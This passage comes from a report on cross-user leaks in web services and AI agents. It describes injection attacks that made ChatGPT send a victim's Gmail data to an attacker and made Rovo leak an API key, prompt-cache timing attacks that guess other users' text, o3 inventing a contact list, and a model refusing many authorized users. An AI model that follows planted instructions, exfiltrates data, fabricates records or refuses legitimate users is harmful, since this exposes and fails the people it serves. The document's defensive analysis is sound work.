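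Most such leaks expose data, but some pass on permissions. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes an entry from November 2026 for Radicale, a calendar and address-book server. Versions from 3.3.0 up to 3.8.3 did not reset a user's group memberships between requests. After a group member logged in, an attacker could send a request with no credentials and read and change the group's calendars. This closely resembles Bob inheriting Alice's standing grant from a shared agent object.

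### GitHub's misrouted logins

On 2 March 2021, a GitHub user reported that the site had logged them in as somebody else, and another user reported the same thing a few hours later. GitHub's *How we found and fixed a rare race condition* (2021) traces the fault to a dictionary called `env`, which held the details of the current web request. The web server, Unicorn, kept one `env` per process and emptied it between requests instead of creating a new one.

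That had caused no trouble for users until GitHub moved a routine check into a background thread to make pages faster. When an error occurred in that thread, the error-reporting code copied information from whatever request was in progress, including a way to reach `env`. With Alice and Bob as the two logged-in users, the fault went like this:

| Step | Main thread | Background thread |
|---|---|---|
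| 1 | A visitor who is not logged in opens a page | |
| 2 | | An error occurs, and the error report copies the visitor's request context |
| 3 | Alice's request starts and puts her session cookie in `env` | |
| 4 | | The report looks up who was logged in, finds no record, and starts a login check with the cookie in `env` |
| 5 | Alice's request ends, and Bob's request starts and passes its own login check | |
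| 6 | | The late login check finishes and writes Alice's cookie into `env` |
| 7 | Bob receives his own page with Alice's cookie | |

From then on, Bob's browser was logged in as Alice. The sequence had to begin with a visitor who was not logged in, because the error report would not have started another login check if a user had already been on record. Emptying `env` between requests didn't help, because the background thread held a reference to the dictionary itself and could read whatever the next request put there.

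GitHub (2021) believes that fewer than 0.001% of logged-in sessions were affected. The bug was live for less than two weeks in total, at various times between 8 February and 5 March. GitHub removed the background thread on 5 March and patched Unicorn three days later to stop requests from sharing `env`. It then logged everyone out, because it could not rule out from its logs that somebody had received the wrong cookie and not yet used it.

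The investigators first suspected a recent change to the load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. They ruled it out because the affected users' requests had gone through different machines. They also found that a single process had handled both users' requests. In one of the two reported cases, the requests ran one after the other, and in the other case, two more requests ran between them. This would have been much harder to find if the log had recorded users and pages but not the process.

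### Saved pages at Steam and mixed-up cameras at Wyze

Steam is an online game store run by Valve. On Christmas Day 2015, attackers flooded it with traffic, and a partner company served saved (cached) copies of pages to reduce the load on Valve's servers. Valve (2015) explains that during a second wave, a new configuration also cached pages made for logged-in users. If Alice opened her account page, the cache could save a copy and send it to Bob when he opened his.

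Between 11:50 and 13:20 Pacific time, the cache may have shown pages belonging to about 34,000 users to other people. Some pages contained a billing address, purchase history or the last two digits of a credit card number. Valve had initially said, in a statement SteamDB reproduced, that the fault lasted less than an hour. Users and Gamers Nexus staff noticed it the same day (*Santa Delivers Valve a Steaming Pile of Coal, Account Caching Issue*, 2015). Valve shut the store until it had reviewed the caching rules and its partner had deleted every saved page.

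Wyze, which sells home security cameras, had a different kind of cache failure on 16 February 2024. An AWS outage had taken its cameras offline for several hours, and they all reconnected at about the same time. According to Wyze's *Update on Investigation of 2/16/24 Security Issue* (2024), a recently added caching library could not handle the load and mixed up which camera belonged to which user. About 13,000 users received small preview images from other people's cameras, and 1,504 tapped on them. Most taps only enlarged the image, but a few opened a video.

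Users reported the problem, and Wyze removed access to the page that showed the images. Wyze's early count was far too low. Android Authority (2024) reports that a co-founder had mentioned at least dozens of affected users. The final figure in Wyze (2024), a little under 0.25% of all users, includes both the people who received images and the people whose images were shown to others.

Wyze removed the library and added another check before a user can open a video. It also stopped using a cache to check which user owns which device. That last change suggests the earlier access check relied on the cache. If so, the check may have run every time and still approved the wrong people.

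### Cancelled requests at ChatGPT

In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see titles from another user's chat history. OpenAI traced the problem to redis-py, an open-source library its server used to fetch user information from Redis, a fast data store. The server ran on asyncio, and its requests took turns using a shared pool of connections.

The library matched answers to queries on each connection only by their order. Suppose the application queries Redis for Alice's account details, but her request is cancelled before the application reads the answer. The connection returns to the pool with her details still unread. When Bob's request uses the same connection to fetch his details, it receives Alice's. The library had no request numbers to compare, unlike MCP's TypeScript kit, where the fault involved two clients that happened to use the same number.

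Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and Bob would have seen an error, but sometimes the type matched and the server accepted the data as his. The problem became much more frequent at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when OpenAI made a change that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period. The information included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers.

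OpenAI believes that far fewer people's details actually reached someone else, because a subscriber had to open a particular page or email to see them. The emails are relevant to agents because the software acted on a misread record, sending some subscription confirmations to the wrong users, and nobody could take them back.

OpenAI gave the library's maintainers a patch and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. It did not explain how it learned of the fault.

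### Why testing misses them

A test with one user could not have revealed any of these leaks, because every cookie, saved page and leftover answer would have belonged to that user. Heavy traffic triggered some of the leaks, but it was not always necessary. The attack on Steam led to a hurried change in its caching rules, and the faulty configuration could then have shown Alice's page to Bob even when traffic was light.

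The hosting company Railway made a similar mistake, with no attacker involved. *Incident Report* (Cooper, 2026) describes how an engineer accidentally turned on caching for about 0.05% of the domains that had it switched off. For 52 minutes on 30 March 2026, visitors to those sites could receive pages made for other people. Opening the same private page from two test accounts, one after the other, would have had a good chance of revealing the problem.

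Faults that depend on timing are harder to catch. On 12 March 2026, customers of Lloyds Banking Group in the UK saw strangers' transactions in their banking apps. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds admits coding fault exposed customer transactions* quotes the bank as saying this could happen when customers requested their transactions "within small fractions of a second" of each other. Up to 447,936 customers may have seen other people's transactions or had their own shown to others. *Nearly half a million customers hit by Lloyds IT glitch* (Kalia, 2026) reports that the exposed data included national insurance numbers. The bank had introduced the defect overnight, and its tests had not detected it.

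To see why, suppose two requests mix only if the second arrives within 10 milliseconds of the first. If testers send requests at random times, averaging one every ten seconds, the chance that another request follows that closely is about 0.1%. At 100 requests a second, it is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. The same code could therefore pass a week of manual testing and fail within a second under heavy morning traffic.

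Simpler mistakes can also go unnoticed until traffic is heavy. In a separate outage, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new group of Redis servers with the wrong connection limit. The error got through staging and a limited trial release because neither had enough traffic to reach the limit.

All of these faults also followed a recent change. Knowing this can help an operator find the cause, but the change may have exposed an older flaw. GitHub's `env` was already shared before the background thread made the sharing dangerous. A developer who shares an agent object today may see no harm until someone adds parallel tool calls or a background job.

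### Caches and pools bypass the access check

Access checks usually run in the application's own code, while caches and connection pools often work outside it. In the forum thread *Railway caching all HTTP responses including authenticated API*, a Railway customer found that almost no requests for data were reaching the application. Railway's cache was answering them, so the application couldn't check who was asking. At ChatGPT, the login check could identify one user correctly and the connection pool could still return another user's record.

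Adding another login check would not have fixed either problem. The customer on Railway's forum also tried instructing caches not to store the pages. This apparently had no effect, although Cooper says the cache respected such instructions. Perhaps the cache was already serving saved copies and so never received the new instruction. Railway later said in the thread *Request for Compensation Regarding CDN Incident and Data Exposure Risk* that its caching supplier had also failed to follow the web's caching standard when handling requests with login tokens.

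OpenAI's added check seems the most useful fix to copy, because it compares the owner of the returned data with the user who requested it. It works whether the mix-up came from a cache, a connection or an undiscovered bug. An agent's harness could run the same check on each tool result before the model reads it, provided that the result includes its owner's identifier. That identifier would have to come from the original data source, because a faulty cache could attach the wrong one.

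### Would anyone notice in an agent?

Users alerted GitHub, Steam and Wyze to their leaks. Customers also alerted Lloyds, according to Computer Weekly's *Lloyds banking app ‘glitch’ shows transactions of strangers* (2026). Railway identified a possible problem after 32 minutes, partly from user reports. These cases don't prove that users usually notice first, since a leak that nobody noticed would rarely lead to a public report. But the leaks in these accounts were easy to recognise, because people can tell when they are looking at, for example, a stranger's living room.

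An agent can hide the same evidence. If a tool returns Bob's sales figures in Alice's session, the model may summarise them without mentioning Bob. Leaks of security state are even harder to see. When Bob's new session clears Alice's context label, nothing changes on her screen, and when Bob inherits her standing grant, the only sign is a missing approval prompt.

An agent system is also less likely to detect a mix-up between users' data. Most of ChatGPT's mix-ups caused errors because the server received a different type of data from the one it expected. Many agent tools return plain text, and a model will accept almost any text as an answer. A strict format for tool results would catch some mix-ups, but not those between users who asked for the same kind of record.

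### Longer runs and real actions

Agents overlap far more often than web requests. Suppose a web request takes 50 milliseconds, while an agent's session spends 25 seconds waiting for the model, as in the typical case from *Held While Waiting*. If another user's request arrives every ten seconds on average, the chance that one arrives during the web request is about 0.5%. During the agent's waiting time, it is about 92%. A shared field that causes trouble on a website only at peak hours could therefore cause trouble in an agent with a handful of users. (A fault like GitHub's, which needs several events in an exact order, would not become more common by the same factor.)

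Long runs also give users more time to get impatient and cancel. A user who presses "Stop" while an agent waits for a tool may leave an unread answer in a connection, which is how ChatGPT's leak began. A sensible test for any agent service would be to cancel a run halfway through and then start another user's run on the same connection.

Web developers can prevent many mix-ups by creating a new object for every request, as GitHub did with `env`. This also works for an agent's current user and temporary data. It isn't enough for a context label or a pending approval, because these have to outlast the request and each later lookup could use the wrong key.

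The consequences differ most when an agent acts on what it reads. In the forum thread *What the fk shared user sessions*, Railway reassured a customer that its cache had saved only GET requests, which fetch data. Requests that change something still went to the application under the correct login. This limits the damage on an ordinary website, because a person who sees the wrong account page will probably not act on it.

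When a failure affects only GET requests, that limits the harm much less for an agent than for an ordinary web application. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to email a customer list to her colleagues, and a cache gives the assistant a list that belongs to Bob's company. The assistant sends Bob's customer list under Alice's login and with her permission. Every request that changed something reached the right account, but the GET request had returned the wrong list.

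Cleaning up after a leak is also harder with an agent. Valve could end its leak by deleting the saved pages, but if an agent has read such a page, the text may remain in the conversation history, in a summary and in the provider's copy. The operator would have to find every session that received another user's data and remove that data, along with anything the agent wrote based on it.

GitHub's decision to log everyone out has no exact equivalent for agents either. An agent's operator can cancel all pending approvals and standing grants with little disruption, since users only have to answer again. But clearing all context labels would leave the old text unlabelled. An operator who no longer trusts the stored labels should either end the conversations or give them all the most restrictive label.

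## What has leaked between users in AI products and model servers?

AI services share caches and connection pools between users, as other websites do, and they also share several other things. A *model server*, the program that runs the language model, may process Alice's and Bob's requests on one chip at the same time, and it keeps some of its work on Alice's request in case it can reuse it for Bob's. The products built on model servers may also share code sandboxes and package stores between users. Researchers have found leaks in both the model servers and the products.

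### What a model server shares

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token *j* it computes a key *k* and a value *v*, two lists of numbers that later tokens draw on. When the model processes token *i*, it combines the values of all tokens up to that point:

output(*i*) = Σ a(*i*, *j*) · v(*j*), for all *j* ≤ *i*

The weight a(*i*, *j*) depends on how well the key of token *j* matches a query vector computed from token *i*. Earlier keys and values never change, so the server stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them for every new token. With *prefix caching*, the server also keeps them after the request ends and reuses them for any later request that begins with exactly the same tokens. Only a shared beginning can be reused, because a token's key and value depend on all the tokens before it. Prefix caching saves agents a lot of computation,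 since their instructions and tool lists can fill thousands of tokens at the start of every request.

Servers also group requests into *batches* and run them through the model together. Each request should get the same answer it would get alone, but batching introduces small differences. In 2025 Horace He, of the AI company Thinking Machines, sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. The number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. Strictly, this breaks noninterference, because Bob's traffic can change Alice's answer, though Bob would learn nothing from it.

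Some model designs can leak information between users whose requests are processed in the same batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. If the experts choose their tokens from the whole batch, Alice's tokens compete with Bob's for places, and Bob can learn about Alice's tokens from which of his own are not chosen. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Itay Yona and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could recover a victim's entire prompt this way, with about 100 queries per token. However, the attack was tested on a two-layer version of the model Mixtral in which experts chose tokens, whereas Mixtral normally lets tokens choose experts. The attacker also had to keep landing in the victim's batch.

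Data can also leak through the chip's memory. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits reported that some graphics chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, a flaw called LeftoverLocals. On one AMD chip, another program could collect about 181 megabytes of leftover data for each question put to a small language model, enough to reconstruct the answer. An attacker must be able to run a program on the same chip, which customers of a model provider normally can't do.

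Caches of whole answers are simpler and more dangerous. A *semantic cache* returns a stored answer when a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. This works for "What is the capital of France?", but if Alice and then Bob ask "What is in my notes?", Bob could get Alice's answer, just as he could from the shared middleware dictionary. Tuning the similarity threshold won't prevent this unless the cache searches only Bob's own entries.

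### How response time reveals another user's text

The key-value cache never hands Alice's text to Bob. What he can observe is speed. If a prompt has *n* tokens, of which the first *m* are in the cache, and the server reads *s* tokens per second, the answer begins after roughly:

T = T₀ + (*n* − *m*) / *s*

T₀ covers everything else, such as network delay. Suppose the server reads 10,000 tokens per second and Bob sends a 5,000-token draft contract. If the answer starts half a second sooner than usual, somebody else has probably sent that contract recently. Bob doesn't learn who sent it or what they asked about it, but in a merger, just knowing that someone else sent it could be valuable.

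Bob can also use the cache to guess text he has never seen. If the cache matches token by token, he can test one token at a time and keep the one that gives a longer match. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, finding 16 unknown tokens this way takes at most 1.6 million guesses, compared with up to 10⁸⁰ if he had to guess all 16 at once. He needs far fewer guesses if he uses a language model to propose likely next words.

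Guanlong Wu and colleagues built such an attack in *I Know What You Asked*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security symposium. SGLang, the server software they studied, could put requests with the longest cached match at the front of the queue. The attacker sent many guesses together and watched which answer came back early, so there was no need to measure small time differences. They tested attackers who knew the template around the victim's text, who knew the text but not the template, and who knew neither.

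The attack is harder on a commercial service. Bob's guess enters the cache as soon as he sends it, so a second try will be fast whether or not Alice sent the same text. He gets only one clean measurement per guess and can't average out the noise by repeating it. Other customers' traffic may also push Alice's text out of the cache before he tests for it. The attack is probably realistic only against a form letter or medical questionnaire in which Bob already knows everything except a name or a diagnosis.

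### How many providers shared a cache

Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford tested live services for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, published in February 2025. They sent a prompt from one account, then a prompt with the same beginning from another, and measured the time to the first token of the answer. They then tested statistically whether these times came from the same distribution as the times for fresh random prompts. By varying the accounts, they could tell whether a cache served one user, one organisation or everybody.

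An audit of 17 providers found signs of caching at eight, and seven of those, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all their customers. The researchers played both attacker and victim, so the audit shows that information could leak between customers, but it isn't evidence that anyone had stolen a prompt. They reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

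OpenAI's documentation now says that organisations do not share prompt caches. Anthropic already separated caches by organisation, and in February 2026 it began separating them by workspace, a subdivision that a customer can create, on its own API. These boundaries protect companies from each other, but not Alice from Bob if the application they both use calls the provider under one account. If that application lets users write their own prompts and see answers arrive word by word, it may reproduce among its users the leak that the provider fixed.

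### Salting the cache

The usual remedy is a *salt*, a value mixed into the cache key so that identical text gives different keys for different customers. The open-source model server vLLM splits a prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and computes a key *h* for each block *b* with a hash function H, which turns any input into a short fingerprint:

h(1) = H(salt, b(1))  and  h(*i*) = H(h(*i* − 1), b(*i*))

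Each block's key includes the previous block's key, so adding a salt to the first block changes every key. Alice's contract and Bob's identical contract then have separate cache entries, and Bob's request is slow even if Alice's ran a second earlier. vLLM takes the salt from the request's `cache_salt` field. As with other scope keys, the application has to set it from the verified login.

A developer who uses a commercial provider can get much the same effect by putting a secret random string for each customer into the prompt, because everything after that string stops matching across customers. Putting the string at the start would make the provider process the agent's instructions again for each customer, so it is cheaper to put the shared instructions first, then the string, then anything private. Bob could still detect that somebody had used the assistant's standard instructions, which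 he would already know.

vLLM's maintainers published an advisory about the timing leak in May 2025, as CVE-2025-46570, and list version 0.9.0 as the fix. They rated it low, at 2.6 out of 10. An earlier advisory, CVE-2025-25183, describes a different failure of the same cache. vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, which is not designed to resist deliberate collisions, and a change in Python 3.12 made one of its inputs predictable. An attacker could construct a prompt whose key matched that of a different text. The server would then answer the victim's prompt using stored computation from the attacker's. Version 0.7.2 fixed this. A salt that the attacker doesn't know would help here too, because the attacker could no longer work out the victim's keys in advance.

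### One package store behind separate ChatGPT accounts

ChatGPT runs code in *containers*, closed-off environments that cannot contact containers from other accounts. OpenAI did not give them direct internet access either. But code often needs extra software packages, so the containers fetched these from an internal store that all of them could reach.

Alexey Bukhteyev's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, which Check Point Research published on 8 September 2026, reports that a shared data store connected different accounts. A container could attach small pieces of text or other data to items in the store. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a container from a different account could read that data moments later.

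An attack also required the victim's session to look in this shared space, so the attacker had to get an instruction into the victim's chat, for example through a shared conversation or a custom version of ChatGPT. One ordinary message from the victim was then enough. In the demonstration, ChatGPT answered the message and, in the same turn, collected a hidden task from the shared space, fetched email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and left the result for the attacker.

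Gmail's access check worked correctly, because the request came from the victim's session with the victim's permission. A filter on outgoing internet traffic would not have detected the attack either, because the data never had to leave OpenAI's systems. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) contrasts the case with ShadowLeak, a September 2025 attack on ChatGPT that sent stolen email to a server the attacker controlled. The victim's one clue was a caption beside the answer, but medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that it was recorded only after the data had been read.

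OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the store out of service. The reports give no date, but eSecurity Planet says the channel was already gone when Check Point finished its work. Check Point told medianet that it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the compromise of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. It also said that both cases began with the same internal service.

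An information-flow system could have blocked the theft if someone had labelled the package store as both an untrusted source, because strangers could write to it, and a sink, because strangers could read from it. The system would then have stopped a session that had read private email from writing to the store. But installing software looks routine, so a developer listing the tools that need a policy might well leave it out.

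ChatGPT had earlier failed to isolate one user's sessions from each other. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* reports that each user had one code container, shared by all the custom GPTs they opened. If Alice uploaded a file of her finances for one task and then opened a GPT made by a stranger, that GPT had full access to the file. Separating containers by user does not prevent this, because both sessions were hers.

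### Two different problems in Atlassian Rovo

Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian, searches a customer's documents and connected apps. Atlassian tells customers that permission checks and tenant isolation keep their data from being exposed to other customers. On 24 September 2026, a Reddit user called Story_Lost reported that this isolation had failed. Story_Lost wrote that "simple isolation misconfigurations" made other users' and tenants' sessions reachable, and that it was possible to run code inside them. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) reproduces the post.

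If the account is right, this was a worse failure than the one at ChatGPT, because the attacker didn't have to plant an instruction or get the victim's model to follow one. But the public evidence is limited. The post says the finding was "rated Critical" but not by whom, and it doesn't say whether anyone read customer data. OffSeq's technical analysis is machine-generated and mostly restates the post, so it shouldn't count as confirmation. The analysis listed no patch on the day of the report.

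Rovo had also been in the news in August for a separate problem that is easy to confuse with this one. The Hacker News (2026) describes a one-click attack that got Rovo to send out a private API key from Confluence, Atlassian's document system. Atlassian deployed a fix on 8 July, and the person who reported the problem received $6,000. The attacker could reach only what the signed-in victim could reach, so the attack did not cross the boundary between tenants, and better session isolation would not have stopped it. Limits on where Rovo could send private data might have, but they would be little help against someone who can already run code inside another customer's session.

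### When a leak looks like an invented answer

Incidents with Meta's agent Muse show how hard it is to recognise a leak from the outside. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts by employees who received chats that seemed meant for other people. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) recounts that one employee had been asking about fishing weather when Muse added that his Capital One balance was $2722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance $5899.57. Another conversation, about picking up a coffee table, raised worries about a "possible cross-account context leak".

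A member of Meta's Superintelligence team replied that Muse seemed to be hallucinating. Meta had given it built-in prompts to start conversations between sessions, and it tended to make up messages about money and security. This is plausible, since a model that must produce an update when there is no news may well invent some. Ma writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but does not say how.

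A third possible cause of some of the alarming messages is that Muse read notifications on the user's own phone. One employee got a reminder to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and was sure she had never given Muse access to it. A colleague found that his Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Meta's spokesperson said that users have to opt in to this, and that employees have different versions from the public. If Muse got the sister's message from a notification, the reminder was accurate, and it may be a privacy problem but is not a leak between accounts.

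A screenshot looks the same in all three cases. Exact cents don't show that the bank balances are real, since a model can write "$2722.58" as easily as "about $2,700". Finding a customer with that balance would also prove little. There are a million possible amounts below $10,000, and people have downloaded Muse more than ten million times. If each download were one user and balances were spread evenly across that range, about ten users would have exactly $2722.58 by chance. Finding a customer who matched both balances would be much stronger evidence, because even if every user had accounts at both banks, the odds of anyone matching both by coincidence would be about one in 100,000.

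The best evidence of whether the balances were leaked or made up is a record of what the model received before it wrote the message. If the balances appear nowhere in that input, the model made them up, and if they do appear, the record should show which tool or memory supplied them. Without such a record, an operator can't tell a hallucination from a real leak, and one who has correctly blamed hallucination many times may accept that explanation too quickly the next time.

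### What crossed in each case

These cases and the earlier ones involve three kinds of thing passing between users. *Data* is content that one user should not have seen or been affected by. *Commands* make another user's session do something. *Security state* changes what a session is allowed to do.

| Case | What users shared | What crossed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Database connections | Data | OpenAI's own account |
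| Asana's MCP server, 2025 | Not disclosed | Possibly data | Notice to customers |
| MCP's TypeScript kit, 2026 | Transport and server objects | Data, and possibly questions to the user | Security advisory |
| Prompt caches at seven providers | Key-value cache | Data, limited to whether someone had sent a text | Tests on live services |
| vLLM hash collisions | Key-value cache | Data that alters another user's answer | Security advisory |
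| ChatGPT, September 2026 | Package store | Commands to the victim, data back to the attacker | Researchers' demonstration |
| Rovo, September 2026 | Reachable sessions | Commands | One person's report |
| Muse, November 2026 | Nothing established | Nothing established | Employees' posts |
| GitHub, 2021 | Request dictionary | Security state (a login cookie) | GitHub's own account |
| Agent Framework, 2026 | Label, approval and hidden-content stores | Security state, if someone had triggered the faults | Code review and release notes |

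The categories are not ranked by harm. In the September ChatGPT case, the victim's Gmail credential never left the session that held it, but the attacker used it by sending that session a command. For the victim, the result was much the same as if the credential had leaked.

None of these public incidents shows an information-flow label or a pending approval passing from one user to another. Credentials have passed between users, as GitHub's misplaced cookies did, and the Radicale advisory describes group permissions that carried over between requests. The evidence for label and approval leaks comes from reviewers' comments, release notes and advisories. The closest case to a leaked approval is a fault in MCP's TypeScript SDK that could have shown Alice's "Delete 3 files?" prompt on Bob's screen, described in an advisory with no reported victim.

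This absence is weak evidence that such leaks are rare. FIDES has been available only since May 2026, so few services can have had labels to mix up, and users can't report a wrong label because they can't see labels. A misdirected approval should be easier to spot, because it ends in a comment or payment that nobody remembers allowing. But unless the server recorded which answer released the call and whose session it came from, the operator may conclude that the user clicked "Allow" and forgot.

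## What if users are meant to share a conversation or a memory?

Some assistants are useful because one person's messages affect what others get. A team may add an assistant to its group channel so that everyone sees the same answers. A project may keep a shared memory so that Bob doesn't have to repeat what Alice already explained. A department may want its assistant to learn from every question its staff ask. Noninterference would forbid all of this, but these groups still need rules for what may pass between members, who may see it and who can allow an exception.

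### Why "private" is not enough

Agent Framework's version of FIDES has three confidentiality levels, and the label "private" doesn't show whose data it covers. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol share a planning channel, and the assistant reads Alice's draft contract and Bob's staffing plan. Both documents get the label "private", and so does anything the assistant writes from them. If the software lets private data into the channel, Bob can see Alice's contract. If it keeps private data out, the three can't discuss a budget that all of them may read. More levels wouldn't help, because Alice's document is no more secret than Bob's but has different readers.

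GitHub's MCP server has the same limitation. Microsoft, which worked with GitHub on the server's labels, explains that content from any private repository counts as private and trusted. Two private repositories with entirely different members therefore get the same label.

A label can instead list the people who may read the data. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who would like to know the figures but may not see them yet. Anything the agent writes after reading both emails may go only to people who could read both:

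{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send its reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could reply without asking. The rule is still that the most restrictive label wins, since a shorter list of readers is more restrictive.

Before posting in a group channel, the software has to compare the message's readers with the channel's members. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams, its workplace chat program, fetches the current member list and computes:

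missing = members(channel) − readers(message)

If nobody is missing from the list of readers, the agent can post. Otherwise, the software asks a person and identifies who would newly see the content. The policy is meant to stop prompt injections from widening the audience, so it skips this comparison if the agent has read only trusted text. An agent that misunderstood a trusted request could still post Priya's figures in the wrong channel, so a team that worries about ordinary mistakes should remove that exception. The check also doesn't cover people who join a channel after the content is posted, who can often read its old messages.

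### When nobody may read the answer

Suppose Alice has a supplier's quote that only she and Carol may read, and Bob has a plan for job cuts that only he and Dan may read. In a shared session, Alice and Bob ask the assistant whether the project can afford the supplier. It reads both documents:

{Alice, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Dan} = ∅

No one is allowed to read the answer, including the two people who asked. The context label also stays empty for the rest of the session, so the assistant can't tell them when their next meeting is. Hiding the documents behind references, as FIDES does with untrusted text, would limit the empty label to the answer drawn from them.

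Someone still has to release that answer. If Alice could do it alone, she could expose Bob's job cuts, so each owner should be able to extend only the reader list for their own data. If Alice adds Bob to the readers of her quote, the intersection becomes {Bob}. Bob can then read the answer and decide whether to add Alice to his own list, which would make the intersection {Alice, Bob}. This order is useful because Bob sees exactly what he would be releasing. The software has to store each source's list separately, because an empty intersection doesn't show whose permission is missing.

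Owners can also release less information. *MNC* (2026) considers a scheduling task in which users' agents know why people are unavailable, but the coordinator only needs a time that works. Under its approach, the application or its policy authority sets the terms of disclosure, rather than the receiving agent. This is sensible because a receiving agent has good reason to ask for more. But removing words such as "medical" may not be enough, because the pattern of someone's free hours can reveal why they are unavailable. Bob has a similar problem. If the assistant answers "yes, from March", Alice, who knows the supplier's price, may work out roughly how much the job cuts will save.

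### How one user's valid rule spoils another's answer

Reader lists control who sees information, but they don't show whether it applies to the person who sees it. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of shared memory, calls the resulting failures "unintentional cross-user contamination". Suppose Bob tells a hospital's assistant that by "last year" he means the past 12 months, and the assistant stores this. Carol later asks how many patients came last year, meaning the calendar year, but the assistant uses Bob's definition and gives her a count for the wrong period. Bob did nothing wrong, and Carol has no reason to suspect a problem.

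Yang and colleagues tested two agents, both using GPT-4o. The first, EHRAgent, writes code to answer questions about hospital records, in this case from two databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. It saves each question with its background knowledge and code, and reuses similar saved entries later. The second, from a framework called MURMUR, works in a simulated Slack workspace where its whole conversation history is shared.

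The researchers wrote 34 rules that were reasonable for the user who gave them, and paired each with up to three later tasks from other users. The agents could complete all of these tasks when they had not seen the earlier conversation. The table shows how often the rule changed the result, before and after a cleaning step.

| What passes to the next user | Example | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
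| A meaning (semantic) | "Lab tests" now includes microbiology cultures | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| A way to process results (transformation) | The agent reports a count of 1 as "nonzero" | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| A way of working (procedural) | The agent skips messages with links when it counts a user's messages | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All rules | | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

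In the cleaning step, a model rewrote each interaction before the agent stored it, keeping the task and the facts but removing personal preferences and local rules. If the model couldn't separate them, the agent stored nothing. This worked well in Slack, where the shared state was only conversation. It worked less well with EHRAgent, which also saved code that the cleaning step didn't change. For example, one user wanted only the size of a change in a patient's respiration, so the code subtracted the lowest value from the highest. That code remained after cleaning removed the user's request, and a later user who asked for the change got 26 instead of −1.

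Wrong answers like this are hard to notice. Almost all the failures on eICU were confident but incorrect answers. On MIMIC-III, a more complicated database, 41% of the failures produced no answer, so users could at least see that something had gone wrong.

The rates probably don't show how often this happens in a real department. EHRAgent's memory contained only five records after the first user's request, and it retrieved four for each question. Yang and colleagues also made the paired questions similar on purpose. The experiment therefore measures how often an agent misapplies a rule it has almost certainly just read. With a larger memory, the agent would retrieve any one rule less often, but there would be many more rules to retrieve. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be better at recognising that a rule was meant for someone else.

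FIDES wouldn't catch this contamination, because Bob is a trusted colleague and Carol may read his rule. The memory has to record the conditions under which the rule applies. Yang and colleagues suggest storing the user, task and scope with each item, checking the item again before reusing it for another user's task, and writing new code instead of copying old code. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) adds time to the stored details, so that the software can identify the current version of a fact.

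A record of where information came from also helps when the information is false. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 public experiment in which several AI agents shared a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, looking for the list, created an empty file with its name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. If the file had recorded who created it and on what evidence, the agents could have told it apart from a real list.

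### Do models keep track of who may know what?

Reid and colleagues doubt that developers can avoid labels by telling the model who may know what, because most models learn from conversations with one user and have no reliable way to track whose information is whose. Their review cites an older test by Mireshghallah and colleagues that found a leakage rate of roughly 40% in meeting summaries, and evidence that models withhold information less reliably as conversations get longer.

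*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* reports newer results on this for 26 models. In one of its tests, the model controls access to a resource such as a salary database and has an explicit list of who may use it. Some users try to get in by falsely claiming authorization, applying pressure or playing a role. The study scores models on privacy (refusing unauthorized users) and utility (helping authorized ones).

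GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for utility, so it often failed people who had a right to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 for privacy and 84.1 for utility, though its privacy score was 99.7 in the first of ten rounds. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had the best balance, with 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for utility. A model can therefore do fairly well on both, but checking only its first reply would miss much of the risk.

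The study also reran some conversations with only the attacker or only the authorized user present. With the attacker alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less, but GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B leaked more. GPT-5.2's privacy score fell from 100 to 68.1, perhaps because legitimate users' requests had served as reminders of the rules. All four models helped authorized users more when those users were alone. Difficulty keeping several users apart therefore explains only part of the results.

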